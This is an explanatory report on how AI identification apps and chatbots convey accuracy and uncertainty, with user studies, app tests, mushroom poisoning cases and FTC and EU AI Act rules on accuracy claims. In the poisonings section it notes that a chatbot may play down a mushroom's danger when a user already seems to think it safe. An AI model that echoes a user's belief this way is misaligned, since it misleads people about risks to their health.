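An app can also decline to name anything when its confidence is low or the photo looks unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for photos like the hard distorted ones in their study. On those photos, people who saw only the classifier's top answer, which was nearly always wrong, scored 7 to 11 percentage points lower than people who saw no prediction. But the participants could rely on their own knowledge of everyday objects, while a user who gets no name for a mushroom may have no such knowledge to use. That outcome is still safe for a forager, provided they don't take the missing name to mean that the app found nothing wrong.

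Trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* could silence an AI teammate that kept giving wrong answers. Wrong answers lost points, and eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than would have been best, often after it had lost the team points. The players were experienced and heard the right answers as they went along. Most app users aren't told the right answers, so developers would have to decide for them when the app should withhold an answer.

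Declining to answer can raise an app's accuracy figure without improving the classifier. If the 90% accurate mushroom app described earlier declined the 200 photos it was unsure about, it would be right on 98.75% of the photos it answered. Reporting the higher figure is honest only with a note that the app declines one photo in five.

Users may also keep trying until they get a name. Suppose a photo of an unlisted mushroom has a 20% chance of passing the app's checks and getting a wrong name. If each attempt is independent, someone who takes five photos has a 67% chance of getting at least one wrong name, and the app will probably display it without showing that it declined the other photos. An app could reduce this risk by treating several photos taken in the same place within a few minutes as one request.

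### Explaining the limits before first use

All these displays appear with an answer, but developers can also tell people what to expect before they start. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay users want AI explained, found that almost all its participants understood an accuracy figure for a classifier. Seeing one reminded them that the AI makes mistakes. They didn't think it needed repeating with every answer, and one said, "you should know before you use AI".

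The kind of mistake people expect matters as well as the number. In the experiment with meeting-request software mentioned earlier (Kocielnik and colleagues, 2019), people thought the version tuned to avoid false alarms was less accurate. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) adds that they were also less willing to accept it, even though the software was right only half the time. One likely reason is that dismissing a false alarm takes a second, while a missed request could mean a missed meeting. The preference could reverse where false alarms have serious consequences, as it did for the burglar alarm that called the police in the survey by Kay and colleagues.

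A warning about a specific weakness can have an unexpected effect. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI assessments of skin marks, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Before starting, one group received only basic information. Three other groups also saw examples of confident results, unconfident results or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same mark could change the AI's result a great deal.

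Although the fifth group was told about a limitation, its average trust in the AI during the task was 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group with basic information. Its estimates of the AI's accuracy were also about six points higher. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty. But the extra trust could also have come from the examples, because the group that saw the same two kinds of example without the limitation averaged about 71, which wasn't clearly different from either group.

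The limitation group was also the only one to differ reliably from the basic group in how closely its trust ratings for individual cases matched the AI's performance, and it did so on only three of the six performance measures that the researchers tried. Which 15 cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductions added about 3%. People's judgement didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses.

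### Company advice and the evidence for it

Apple, Google and Microsoft all publish advice on these questions. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) collects similar recommendations, such as telling new users what a product can and can't do, how it may change and how they can improve it. Experiments have tested parts of this advice, though usually not in the companies' own products.

| Advice | Closest test | Result |
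| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple: display confidence only if it matches the quality of the results | City photos (Li and colleagues) | Scores ten points too high led people to adopt more wrong answers |
| Apple: consider categories such as "high chance" | Chatbot screenshots (Warren and colleagues) | Slightly more trust than with percentages, but no measure of reliance |
| Google PAIR: explain what the model is good and bad at | Skin marks (Ventura and colleagues) | More trust than with basic information, and an uncertain effect on calibration |
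| Microsoft: don't let a general performance figure replace alerts about likely failures | Cat and dog photos (Harris and colleagues) | People corrected more than four of five errors when a warning marked every one |

The advice to check calibration has the best support. The test of alerts overstates how well they would work in practice, because no real app can mark every mistake. Apple's suggestion of categories may be sensible for apps whose scores are too rough to justify a percentage, but none of the evidence here shows that people make better decisions when they see categories.

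### When a chatbot puts its confidence into words

Someone who sends the same photo to a chatbot usually gets a few fluent sentences and no score, so the wording has to express any uncertainty, as in "this looks like a field mushroom, but I can't rule out a death cap". In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, much less common than searching online.

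In one experiment, some screenshots of chatbot answers showed confidence through wording instead of a label. A confident answer began with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", while an unsure one advised people to double-check because few sources gave the same instructions. Wording did no better than labels or percentages at changing how accurate people thought the answer was. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust, but confident mistakes still reduced trust in the chatbot more than hesitant ones did.

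A stated number isn't necessarily more informative than words. In the trivia tournament, the AI teammates gave a confidence score and an explanation with each suggestion. When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's score to decide who was right worked little better than chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that they helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. An app that identifies mushrooms might similarly point to the colour of the gills, which a user can check.

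Hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot names 80 of 100 mushrooms correctly and hedges on 20. If 14 of the hedged answers are wrong, the error rate is 70% for hedged answers and 7.5% for the rest. If the chatbot hedges at random, both groups are wrong about 20% of the time, and users who reject the hedged answers will lose about 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones.

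In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recorded games in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked one from 24 similar pieces. The study's 210 participants read the AI's message and judged whether it had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual vague messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge on choices they knew were wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

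This is a best case, because the researchers knew where the mistakes were. Another group saw hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues found that such hedges can do more harm than good, because people defer to them without making better decisions. They also cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept an AI's answers. Warren and colleagues add that this effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

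The puzzle research also shows that much of an AI's uncertainty can fail to reach the user. The raw probabilities behind the models' choices averaged 97% for choices that were right 53% of the time. The models' estimates were much better calibrated when the researchers asked them separately how likely each piece was to be the right one. But the models rarely expressed this uncertainty in conversation, asking for clarification in only 3.5% of turns (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5).

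Even the separate replies largely missed one source of error. The models' reported uncertainty rose when an instruction was vague, but hardly rose when the table held several easily confused pieces, even though their error rate went from 19% to 50%. If the same is true of photos, a chatbot might hedge about a mushroom in a blurry photo but confidently misidentify a poisonous lookalike in a sharp one.

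## What happens with real apps outside the laboratory?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what people saw and knew which answers were right. With consumer apps, developers write the store listings and design the result screens, and many users cannot check the answers.

### What mushroom apps promise

In the App Store listing for *Mushroom Identifier*, the developer gives the app's "percentage of recognition accuracy" as 95.07% and says it recognises more than 5,000 species of mushrooms. There, the developer also invites people to "take or upload a photo of an insect", claims record results on a large database of insect images and sells subscriptions for "unlimited insect recognition". The developer probably adapted the text from an insect app, so the 95.07% may describe how well a different model recognises insects.

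Even if the figure does refer to mushrooms, it is hard to interpret because the listing gives no test set, counting rule or date. Its two decimal places also imply more precision than almost any test could achieve. A developer would need roughly 18 million test photos to measure an accuracy of about 95% to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The best model in the *FungiTastic* test described earlier named 70.2% of photos correctly, choosing from 2,829 species. A model could reach 95% on easier photos, but a forager would then have little reason to expect the same accuracy in the woods.

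Other listings make claims too vague to test. The App Store page for *Picture Mushroom* advertises "fast and accurate ID", and the listing for *Mushroom ID - Identification* mentions "impressive recognition accuracy".

Some developers go further and promise to tell people what they can eat. The App Store listing for *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* says "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI", then ends with a reminder that the results are AI predictions. *Mushroom ID: Forage Identifier* offers to help users tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The App Store listing for *Mushroom Identification* says users can find out "in just a few seconds" whether a mushroom is edible or dangerous, then warns in the next sentence, "The app can provide false results!"

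That listing also sensibly tells people not to eat a mushroom unless they are completely sure what it is, but a beginner might feel completely sure because the app has just named it. The warning gives no error rate, so a forager can't tell whether to expect one false result in a thousand or one in two. The developer of *Mushrooms - Photo Identifier* gives a clearer instruction: "Do not eat mushrooms identified solely by a photograph." People can follow that rule without judging how reliable the app is.

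*Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* (2026), a review of snakebite apps, found a snake identification app that claimed more than 100% accuracy for each identification. This figure can't be the probability that the identification is correct, because no probability can exceed 100%.

### What users see after taking the photo

Merlin, a free bird identification app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists the birds that best match a user's photo or sound recording. Users can add the place and season to improve the match. Each bird comes with example photos and sounds that users can compare with what they saw or heard. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of the app's developers, who said in 2016 that its photo accuracy was around 90% "if the user's photo is of good quality". That condition is useful because users can act on it.

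iNaturalist, where people share sightings of wildlife, adds a check by other people. As Claypool (2024), in *Mushrooming Risk*, explains, a sighting counts as "research grade" only after at least one other observer has verified it. Picture Mushroom sells verification by an expert, according to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*. A second opinion can catch mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, which a confidence score can't do. But a forager has to wait for it, and may not want to if dinner is due.

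Many identification apps show users little about the model's uncertainty. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a report in the Australian newspaper the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, describes mushroom apps that rank possible matches by probability but display only one name, with no sign of doubt.

### How the apps did in independent tests

The most careful test of mushroom apps is *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson and colleagues, 2023). It used photos of 78 specimens that people had sent to the poisons centre and botanic gardens in the Australian state of Victoria in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers independently ran the photos through three apps, and an expert on fungi confirmed each mushroom's identity. The table shows the share of specimens that each app identified correctly.

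| App | All specimens | Poisonous mushrooms | Death caps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Mushroom Identificator was no better than iNaturalist overall but did best of the three apps on death caps, so the overall figures would have been a poor guide for anyone worried about that species. But the death cap figures probably come from very few specimens. All three percentages are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which is what you would expect if three researchers each checked the same five death caps once.

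The overall figures are uncertain too. With 78 specimens, chance alone would give Picture Mushroom's 49% an interval of about 38–60%, but Hodgson and colleagues report 0–100%. They could have got such a wide interval by calculating it from the three researchers' separate scores. If they did, the app must have done far better for one researcher than for another on the same specimens.

In this kind of count, an app that mistakes one poisonous species for another is counted as wrong, even though its answer would still warn the user not to eat the mushroom. The apps would therefore probably have led someone to eat a smaller share of the poisonous mushrooms than the 56–70% they failed to identify. Hodgson and colleagues still concluded that the apps were not reliable enough, on their own, to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

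A newer study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when the light was poor or when the mushroom was partly hidden by undergrowth, had been cleaned for cooking or was still a young "button".

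The best tool did much better than any in the 2023 test, but the two studies used different tools and photos, so the difference may not reflect progress. An error rate of one in seven is still high for someone who plans to eat what they find. If errors are independent, a forager who uses the tool on ten mushrooms has about a 79% chance of getting at least one wrong name.

Neither study can confirm or refute the 95.07% claim. Hodgson and colleagues tested three other apps, and the newspaper doesn't list the 12 tools in the newer study. The results make the claim less plausible, because the best of those 12 tools was about 86% accurate. To check the claim, someone would have to test the advertised app on photos that its developer had not chosen.

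Testers can also accidentally make apps look good by choosing easy species. *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps* (Common, 2026), a naturalist's blog post, compares six apps on ten familiar British fungi. In it, Common admits that an earlier comparison of plant apps was probably "a little kind" because most of the plants were easy to recognise. Ten species are also too few to rank apps reliably, since an app that names eight correctly could have a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

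An app's accuracy on one group of living things doesn't carry over to another. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026) tested two apps on wild plants in Alberta, Canada. iNaturalist named 66.5% of the plants correctly, nearly double its score on the Victorian mushrooms. Flora Incognita, a plant app, named the right species 79.2% of the time and the right genus 88.4% of the time. It got every photo right for 25 of 112 species, while the species it did worst on were mostly grasses and similar plants. How well the app works for a user therefore depends on which plants they photograph.

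Toxic plants seem to be harder for apps to identify. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (2023) cites an earlier test on 17 toxic plants, in which Pl@ntNet identified eight and PlantSnap one. In the paper's own tests, no app consistently recognised foxglove, a poisonous garden plant.

The review of snakebite apps included a small trial with 24 photos. One app returned no result for any of them. Another identified two snakes correctly, failed to detect a snake in five photos, suggested the wrong venomous species in seven and wrongly called the snake nonvenomous in ten. An accuracy figure of 2 in 24 doesn't distinguish between the 22 failures, but a person with a snakebite who reads "nonvenomous" may not go to hospital.

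### Good ratings for weak results

Users rated some of these apps highly. In October 2021, while people were sending in the Victorian specimens, Mushroom Identificator had an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 and Picture Mushroom 4.2, according to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*. Each had more than a million downloads. The app that advertises 95.07% accuracy has a rating of 4.5 from about 1,100 people.

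These ratings don't necessarily conflict with the test results. Users may photograph easier mushrooms than the ones people send to a poisons centre, and they may be rating the design or the encyclopedia as much as the identifications. But ratings would probably also stay high if users couldn't spot the mistakes. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of laypeople in Germany, found that participants knew little about fungi and were poor at identifying them. A store rating is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, even when it comes from thousands of people.

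### How Merlin users decide what to believe

Birdwatchers are in a better position to judge, and Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of them about Merlin for about an hour each in July and August 2022. The researchers recruited people through birding and AI discussion groups and Twitter, and chose participants ranging from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists. Nineteen of the 20 used the app at least once a week.

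Most participants thought Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten, which is close to the developer's figure of 90%, but they based their estimates mainly on their own experience. Two people were less impressed, one with the sound feature and one with the photo feature. Some beginners said they couldn't judge. One called the app perfect "as far as I know", but added that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes. Another assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate. Many also trusted it because they respected the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

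Although their general trust in Merlin was high, they didn't accept every answer. They were more sceptical when it named a bird that was rare in the area than when it named a common one. This is a sensible use of base rates, because an app that is usually right can still be wrong most of the time when it names something rare, as with the melanoma warnings described earlier. But if the app already takes location into account, a user who also discounts rare birds may be making the same correction twice.

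Participants also considered how hard the bird was to identify. One was more doubtful about female warblers and sparrows, which even experts struggle to tell apart. Kim and colleagues point out that this assumes the birds that are hard for people are also hard for the app, while research suggests that image classifiers often make different mistakes from people.

The photo mattered too. *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, describes one user's routine for getting better answers. The user avoided photos that were blurry or showed birds hidden behind branches, preferred a side view and sometimes increased the contrast before uploading.

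Users checked answers in several ways:

- They compared their photo with Merlin's reference photos, looking at details such as the shape of the bill, or played its recordings until one matched what they had heard.
- They looked for the bird after identifying its song, or listened for it after identifying a photo.
- They asked more experienced birders, including friends, members of online groups and strangers whose local sightings they had found on eBird, a site for recording birds.

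Some users rejected any answer they couldn't check. One never added a bird to their records based on the sound feature alone. People who knew little about birds had fewer ways to check an answer, especially if they couldn't see the bird. They could still ask an expert, but they couldn't easily tell when they needed to.

Comparing photos would also be a weaker check for mushrooms. Claypool notes that a picture of the top of the cap is almost never enough to identify one. A forager may need to examine the underside, the base of the stem, what the mushroom is growing on, how it smells and whether it changes colour when cut. Two mushrooms can look alike in photos but differ in these features.

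### Higher stakes, different choices

No participant described deciding against using Merlin in everyday life. It was free and quick, and a mistake usually led only to some disappointment or a wrong entry in a list. Kim and colleagues therefore asked them to imagine two situations with higher stakes.

In the first, a vet needs to know the species of a sick bird to choose a treatment. Some participants thought the app was worth trying, though one wanted to "triple check" its answer against scientific sources. Others doubted it would help, because a bird that neither they nor the vet recognised would probably be hard for Merlin too. They also pointed out that sick birds are often young, which makes them harder to identify, and that the training photos may include few sick birds. These participants had worked out for themselves that a good average accuracy might not apply to an unusual photo.

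The second situation was a game show where participants could win or lose money by identifying birds using a single resource. Several would choose Merlin if they had only seconds to answer or had to identify a sound, but would otherwise prefer a field guide or other birders. A few chose Merlin mainly because it was familiar and easy to use.

This caution is encouraging, but nobody in the study was looking at an actual sick bird or risking their own money. The participants were active users, many of them keen birders, and former or new users might behave differently. Participants also described their own habits in interviews, and may check fewer answers in practice than they remembered. The study is therefore better evidence of how people are able to judge an app's answers than of how often they do so.

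### The explanations they wanted

Before showing participants new designs, Kim and colleagues asked what they would like to know about the AI. Eight of the 20 wanted Merlin to show how confident it was. One said they could not tell how correct an answer was without a percentage. Another preferred a message that the match might not be exact, or a broader answer such as the wren family.

Most of the birding app users were curious about how the system worked but wouldn't put much effort into finding out, though some would read documentation if it was easy to find. They were much more interested in information they could use while birding, such as when the app tends to fail or which part of a recording contains the bird it has named.

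The researchers then showed them one correct identification and two mistakes that Merlin had really made, each with four mock-up explanations.

| Explanation | What it showed | What people liked | What they disliked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | Parts of the photo that influenced the answer | Some found it intuitive and useful for spotting mistakes | It often highlighted the whole bird |
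| Examples | Training photos that the AI treated as similar | Easy to understand and compare | Added little to Merlin's existing reference photos |
| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", with scores | Similar to how birders identify birds | Vague features and confusing numbers |
| Matching parts | Boxes linking parts of the photo to similar parts of other photos | Visual and specific | Cluttered, and sometimes focused on unhelpful parts such as feet |

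Fourteen of the 20 named the matching parts as a favourite. The same number said they would use explanations to learn to identify birds themselves, which could eventually help them catch the app's mistakes.

Two participants worried about the opposite effect. One said a convincing explanation for a wrong answer would be "detrimental" to beginners, who might learn the wrong thing. The other feared that people would "double down on the incorrect identification". These fears fit the student experiment described earlier, in which explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. Kim and colleagues made the mock-ups by hand, without access to Merlin's model, and didn't measure whether they helped anyone recognise a wrong answer. Participants' preferences are useful for deciding what to test next, but they don't justify adding the explanations to an app that people use to choose their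 food.

### Poisonings after an app said yes

Several people have eaten poisonous mushrooms after checking them with AI. Hunter's *Using AI to spot edible mushrooms could kill you* (2024) mentions an Oregon family who were hospitalised in 2015 after an app indicated that their mushrooms were safe, and an Ohio man who became seriously ill in 2022 after an app misidentified his. Xinhua's *大“申”说辟谣* (2026) describes a man in Zhejiang, China, who cooked wild mushrooms after an AI tool identified them as non-toxic. He went into intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown. According to Sina's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026), disease control offices in several parts of China have warned people not to use AI to decide whether a mushroom is edible.

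Such reports show that some people act on these answers when their health is at stake, which paid experiments can't establish. The reports are less reliable on details. The Wuhan case described earlier involved a four-year-old girl, but 3DM's *AI时代的红利？* (2026), a second-hand account, describes a Wuhan family whose nine-year-old developed liver failure. Either two families in the same city had similar accidents or one of the accounts has the child's age wrong.

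It is even harder to tell from a news story what the person believed and why. They may already have thought the mushroom was edible and treated the app as a formality. 3DM adds that a chatbot may play down the danger if a user's messages suggest that they already think the mushroom is safe. The user could then mistake an echo of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

A missing warning isn't always the explanation either. Qianlong's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) reports an informal test in which a fact-checker gave the same mushroom photo to several AI tools. Some labelled it poisonous, some named only a genus and some explained how to identify it, but all included safety advice. A test with one photo can't establish how often the tools give warnings, and the advice may be so routine that users stop reading it.

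### Why poisoning counts are hard to interpret

French poison centres recorded more than 1,300 mushroom poisonings, including five deaths, between July and December 2020, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The government attributed some of the mix-ups to identification apps but didn't say how many, and a rise in poisonings doesn't show that apps caused it.

The totals also depend heavily on the weather. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intoxications aux champignons* (2022) reported just over 60 cases early in the 2022 season, compared with 330 in the same period of 2021. The French health agency Anses attributed the low number of cases in July and August to heat and drought. A year later the count had roughly doubled, which Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Déjà deux fois plus d'intoxications aux champignons qu'en 2022* (2023) linked to rain. In November 2026, Yang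 reported a suspicion that AI caused the latest jump. Testing it would first require accounting for how many mushrooms grew and how many people picked them.

Many mushroom poisonings have nothing to do with trusting an app. The Victorian poisons centre took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half concerned children under five, who don't check an app before eating a mushroom.

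Even a count of poisonings that follow app use could mislead, because it would rise as apps became more popular. Suppose there are 100,000 foragers, and each year one in 1,000 of those without an app is poisoned, compared with one in 2,000 of those with one. If the share using an app grows from 10% to 60%, poisonings among app users rise sixfold, from 5 to 30, but the total falls from 95 to 70 because apps prevent more poisonings than before. Total poisonings could also rise even though each forager is safer, if apps encourage people to forage who would otherwise have bought their mushrooms in a shop.

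Poisons centres rarely hear about cases in which an app helped. Xinhua mentions a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar crab in a cooked seafood dish, learned from an AI tool that it was highly poisonous and threw the whole dish away. The figures also leave out people who eat a misidentified mushroom that happens to be harmless, though they take much the same risk as the man in Zhejiang did.

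In 2019 Claypool identified some mushrooms as honey mushrooms with the help of books, websites and Seek, an app from iNaturalist. After eating them he felt unwell, read about a deadly lookalike and called an ambulance. He had identified them correctly, and his symptoms came from a panic attack. An app can therefore be right and still leave a user unsure whether what they have eaten is safe.

Relying on an app after eating a wild mushroom may also be dangerous. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), a medical review, warns that false reassurance from an app could delay treatment. This is especially risky with death caps because, as Claypool explains, the vomiting and stomach pain can ease before the toxins damage the liver. Someone who feels better and whose app identified the mushroom as edible may wrongly decide not to call a doctor.

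Poison centres may provide better evidence. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Gare aux applis tueuses* reports that the Paris centre has begun studying how large the problem is. To separate overtrust from bad luck and prior belief, researchers would need to ask each patient whether they used the app before or after eating, exactly what it displayed, what they thought the mushroom was beforehand and whether they would have eaten it anyway. They would also need to ask the same questions of foragers who didn't fall ill.

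## What does the law require of accuracy claims and disclosures?

The developer of one mushroom app chose to advertise an accuracy of 95.07%, while many competitors publish no figure. A company that advertises a figure to Americans must already have evidence for it. Very few laws require developers to publish an accuracy figure, and those that do mainly cover medical devices and other high-stakes products.

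### Evidence has to come before the claim

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC can challenge an accuracy claim if it is false or misleading, or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. To show that a company lacked evidence, the FTC doesn't have to establish how accurate the app really is, so it could challenge a developer who guessed 95% even if the guess happened to be right.

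All three grounds appear in the case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, although customers were submitting marketing copy. In tests, it was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

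An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but whether that is true depends on what the 53% figure measures. The press release describes it as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, while the official notice describes it as the result for non-academic text written by AI. If the notice is right, 53% is the tool's recall, the share of AI-written texts it correctly flagged. A detector that flagged 53 of 100 AI texts and only 5 of 100 human ones would be right 74% of the time, but one that also flagged about half the human texts would do no better than chance. Both results are far below 98%.

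Workado settled, and after a public comment period the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Under the order, Workado:

- may not make claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time;
- must keep that evidence;
- must email eligible customers about the settlement;
- must send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then every year for three more years.

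The proposed order also required the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". For a classifier, this would presumably mean testing the current version on enough items of the kind that customers submit. Under the proposal, Workado also had to describe its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. This would let customers see what the figure was based on, but the FTC's announcement of the final order doesn't list this requirement.

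Each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088. The order binds only Workado, though, and no court ruled on the allegations because the company settled. Other developers can treat the case as a guide to what the FTC expects, but not as a precedent.

### Health claims need scientific evidence

The FTC sets a higher standard for claims about health. In 2015 it took action against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that rated a mole's melanoma risk as low, medium or high from a phone photo and a few details the user entered. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked evidence that the apps could detect melanoma, especially at an early stage. Several agreed in settlements not to claim that an app could detect or diagnose melanoma unless they had tested it on people in clinical studies.

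Calmara, launched in March 2024, was an app for checking a sexual partner for infections from a photo. Its maker, HeHealth, claimed "up to" 94.4% accuracy for more than ten conditions. In July 2024 the FTC (2024) closed its investigation with a letter that described several problems with the evidence:

- Some of the training and test images came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody knew whether they were infected.
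- The company had tested the model on a fairly small number of images, which made the results imprecise.
- Four of the study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants.
- The study covered four infections, not ten or more.
- The model looked for visible signs such as sores, so it was far less likely to be right about people with no symptoms.

FTC staff could find the first three problems stated in HeHealth's own study. The last problem could do the most harm. Suppose an app catches 94% of infections that cause visible sores, but half of infected people have no sores. It would catch only about 47% of infections, and someone with an infected partner could easily get a false all-clear.

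The FTC had also formally notified HeHealth of the standard for claims about health benefits or safety features. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the supporting research objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". The company agreed to shut down the app, remove its advertising claims, refund US customers whose purchases it hadn't fulfilled and delete users' personal data. FTC staff then closed the investigation, partly because Calmara had few American users. The letter says that this doesn't settle whether HeHealth broke the law.

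An app that promises to tell people which mushrooms are safe to eat arguably makes a safety claim too, and its developer might have to meet the same standard. But none of these cases involved mushrooms, and the FTC usually acts after people have bought the product. EU consumer law also bans misleading claims and lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims.

### What the EU AI Act makes developers disclose

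The EU's AI Act goes further, because it requires some developers to publish accuracy figures whether or not they want to advertise them. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of one of the Act's provisions, these systems must be appropriately accurate for their purpose, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must include:

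- the accuracy that can be expected, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people;
- where appropriate, what kind of input it needs and relevant information about the training and test data;
- where applicable, information that helps people interpret its output.

This is much of what someone needs to judge whether a test result applies to their own photos. But neither article sets a minimum accuracy or names the metrics that developers must use. A developer might therefore try to state a single accuracy percentage without separating misses from false alarms. A regulator could object that this leaves out a "relevant" metric. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de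 Reya, adds that developers should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements.

The instructions in Article 13 are for "deployers", and the definition given by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A clinic that uses a skin classifier is a deployer, but someone using one to check a mole at home is not. Article 13 therefore doesn't require instructions that home users can understand, although other laws may.

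### Which AI systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose or the product it belongs to. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's article *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the product rule applies when the AI is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A skin cancer app can be high-risk under this rule as a medical device.

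The other rule covers a list of purposes, including uses in employment, education, law enforcement and credit. The list doesn't include identifying birds, plants or mushrooms. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an AI system whose intended purpose isn't on the list can't be high-risk under this rule.

An ordinary mushroom app falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules because it isn't part of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess. This is true even if its poison warnings give it a safety function. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health.

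Text detectors are harder to classify. The list includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, so a detector sold to schools to catch cheating in exams might be high-risk. The same model probably wouldn't be if it were sold to the public for checking blog posts.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

No developer has to make these accuracy declarations yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the old and new dates.

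| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed purposes, such as education and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some skin apps may not have to comply even then. A developer that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Developers often replace the AI model inside an app, and it isn't obvious which of those updates would count as significant.

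The amendment also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements, including the accuracy declarations, where product law already protects people at least as well. Much of the Act could eventually stop applying to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk* (2026) says that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main rules for medical AI. Skin app users would then depend mostly on what device law requires developers to tell them.

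### Medical devices and app stores

Software usually counts as a medical device when its developer intends it for diagnosing or detecting disease. EU device law requires a device's instructions to describe its performance and bans misleading statements about performance in labelling and advertising.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets requirements by device type. Developers of over-the-counter electrocardiogram apps must test how well the app detects heart rhythm problems and report its sensitivity, along with either its specificity or its positive predictive value. The labelling must summarise the clinical tests and describe situations in which the app may not perform as expected. Developers must also test whether users can interpret the result and understand when to seek medical care.

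The Apple Watch's blood pressure alerts, described earlier, show why separate figures are useful. With its published sensitivity of 41.2% and specificity of 92.3%, the watch would classify about 82% of wearers correctly if 20% of them had high blood pressure. A watch that never gave an alert would classify 80% correctly. Only the sensitivity figure shows that the Apple Watch misses more than half of the people with the condition.

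App stores also have their own rules. Apple's review guidelines require developers to disclose the data and methods behind any accuracy claim about a health measurement, and Apple says it will reject an app whose accuracy or method it can't validate. Under the guidelines, medical apps should also remind users to consult a doctor before making medical decisions. Google Play bans health features that are misleading or potentially harmful.

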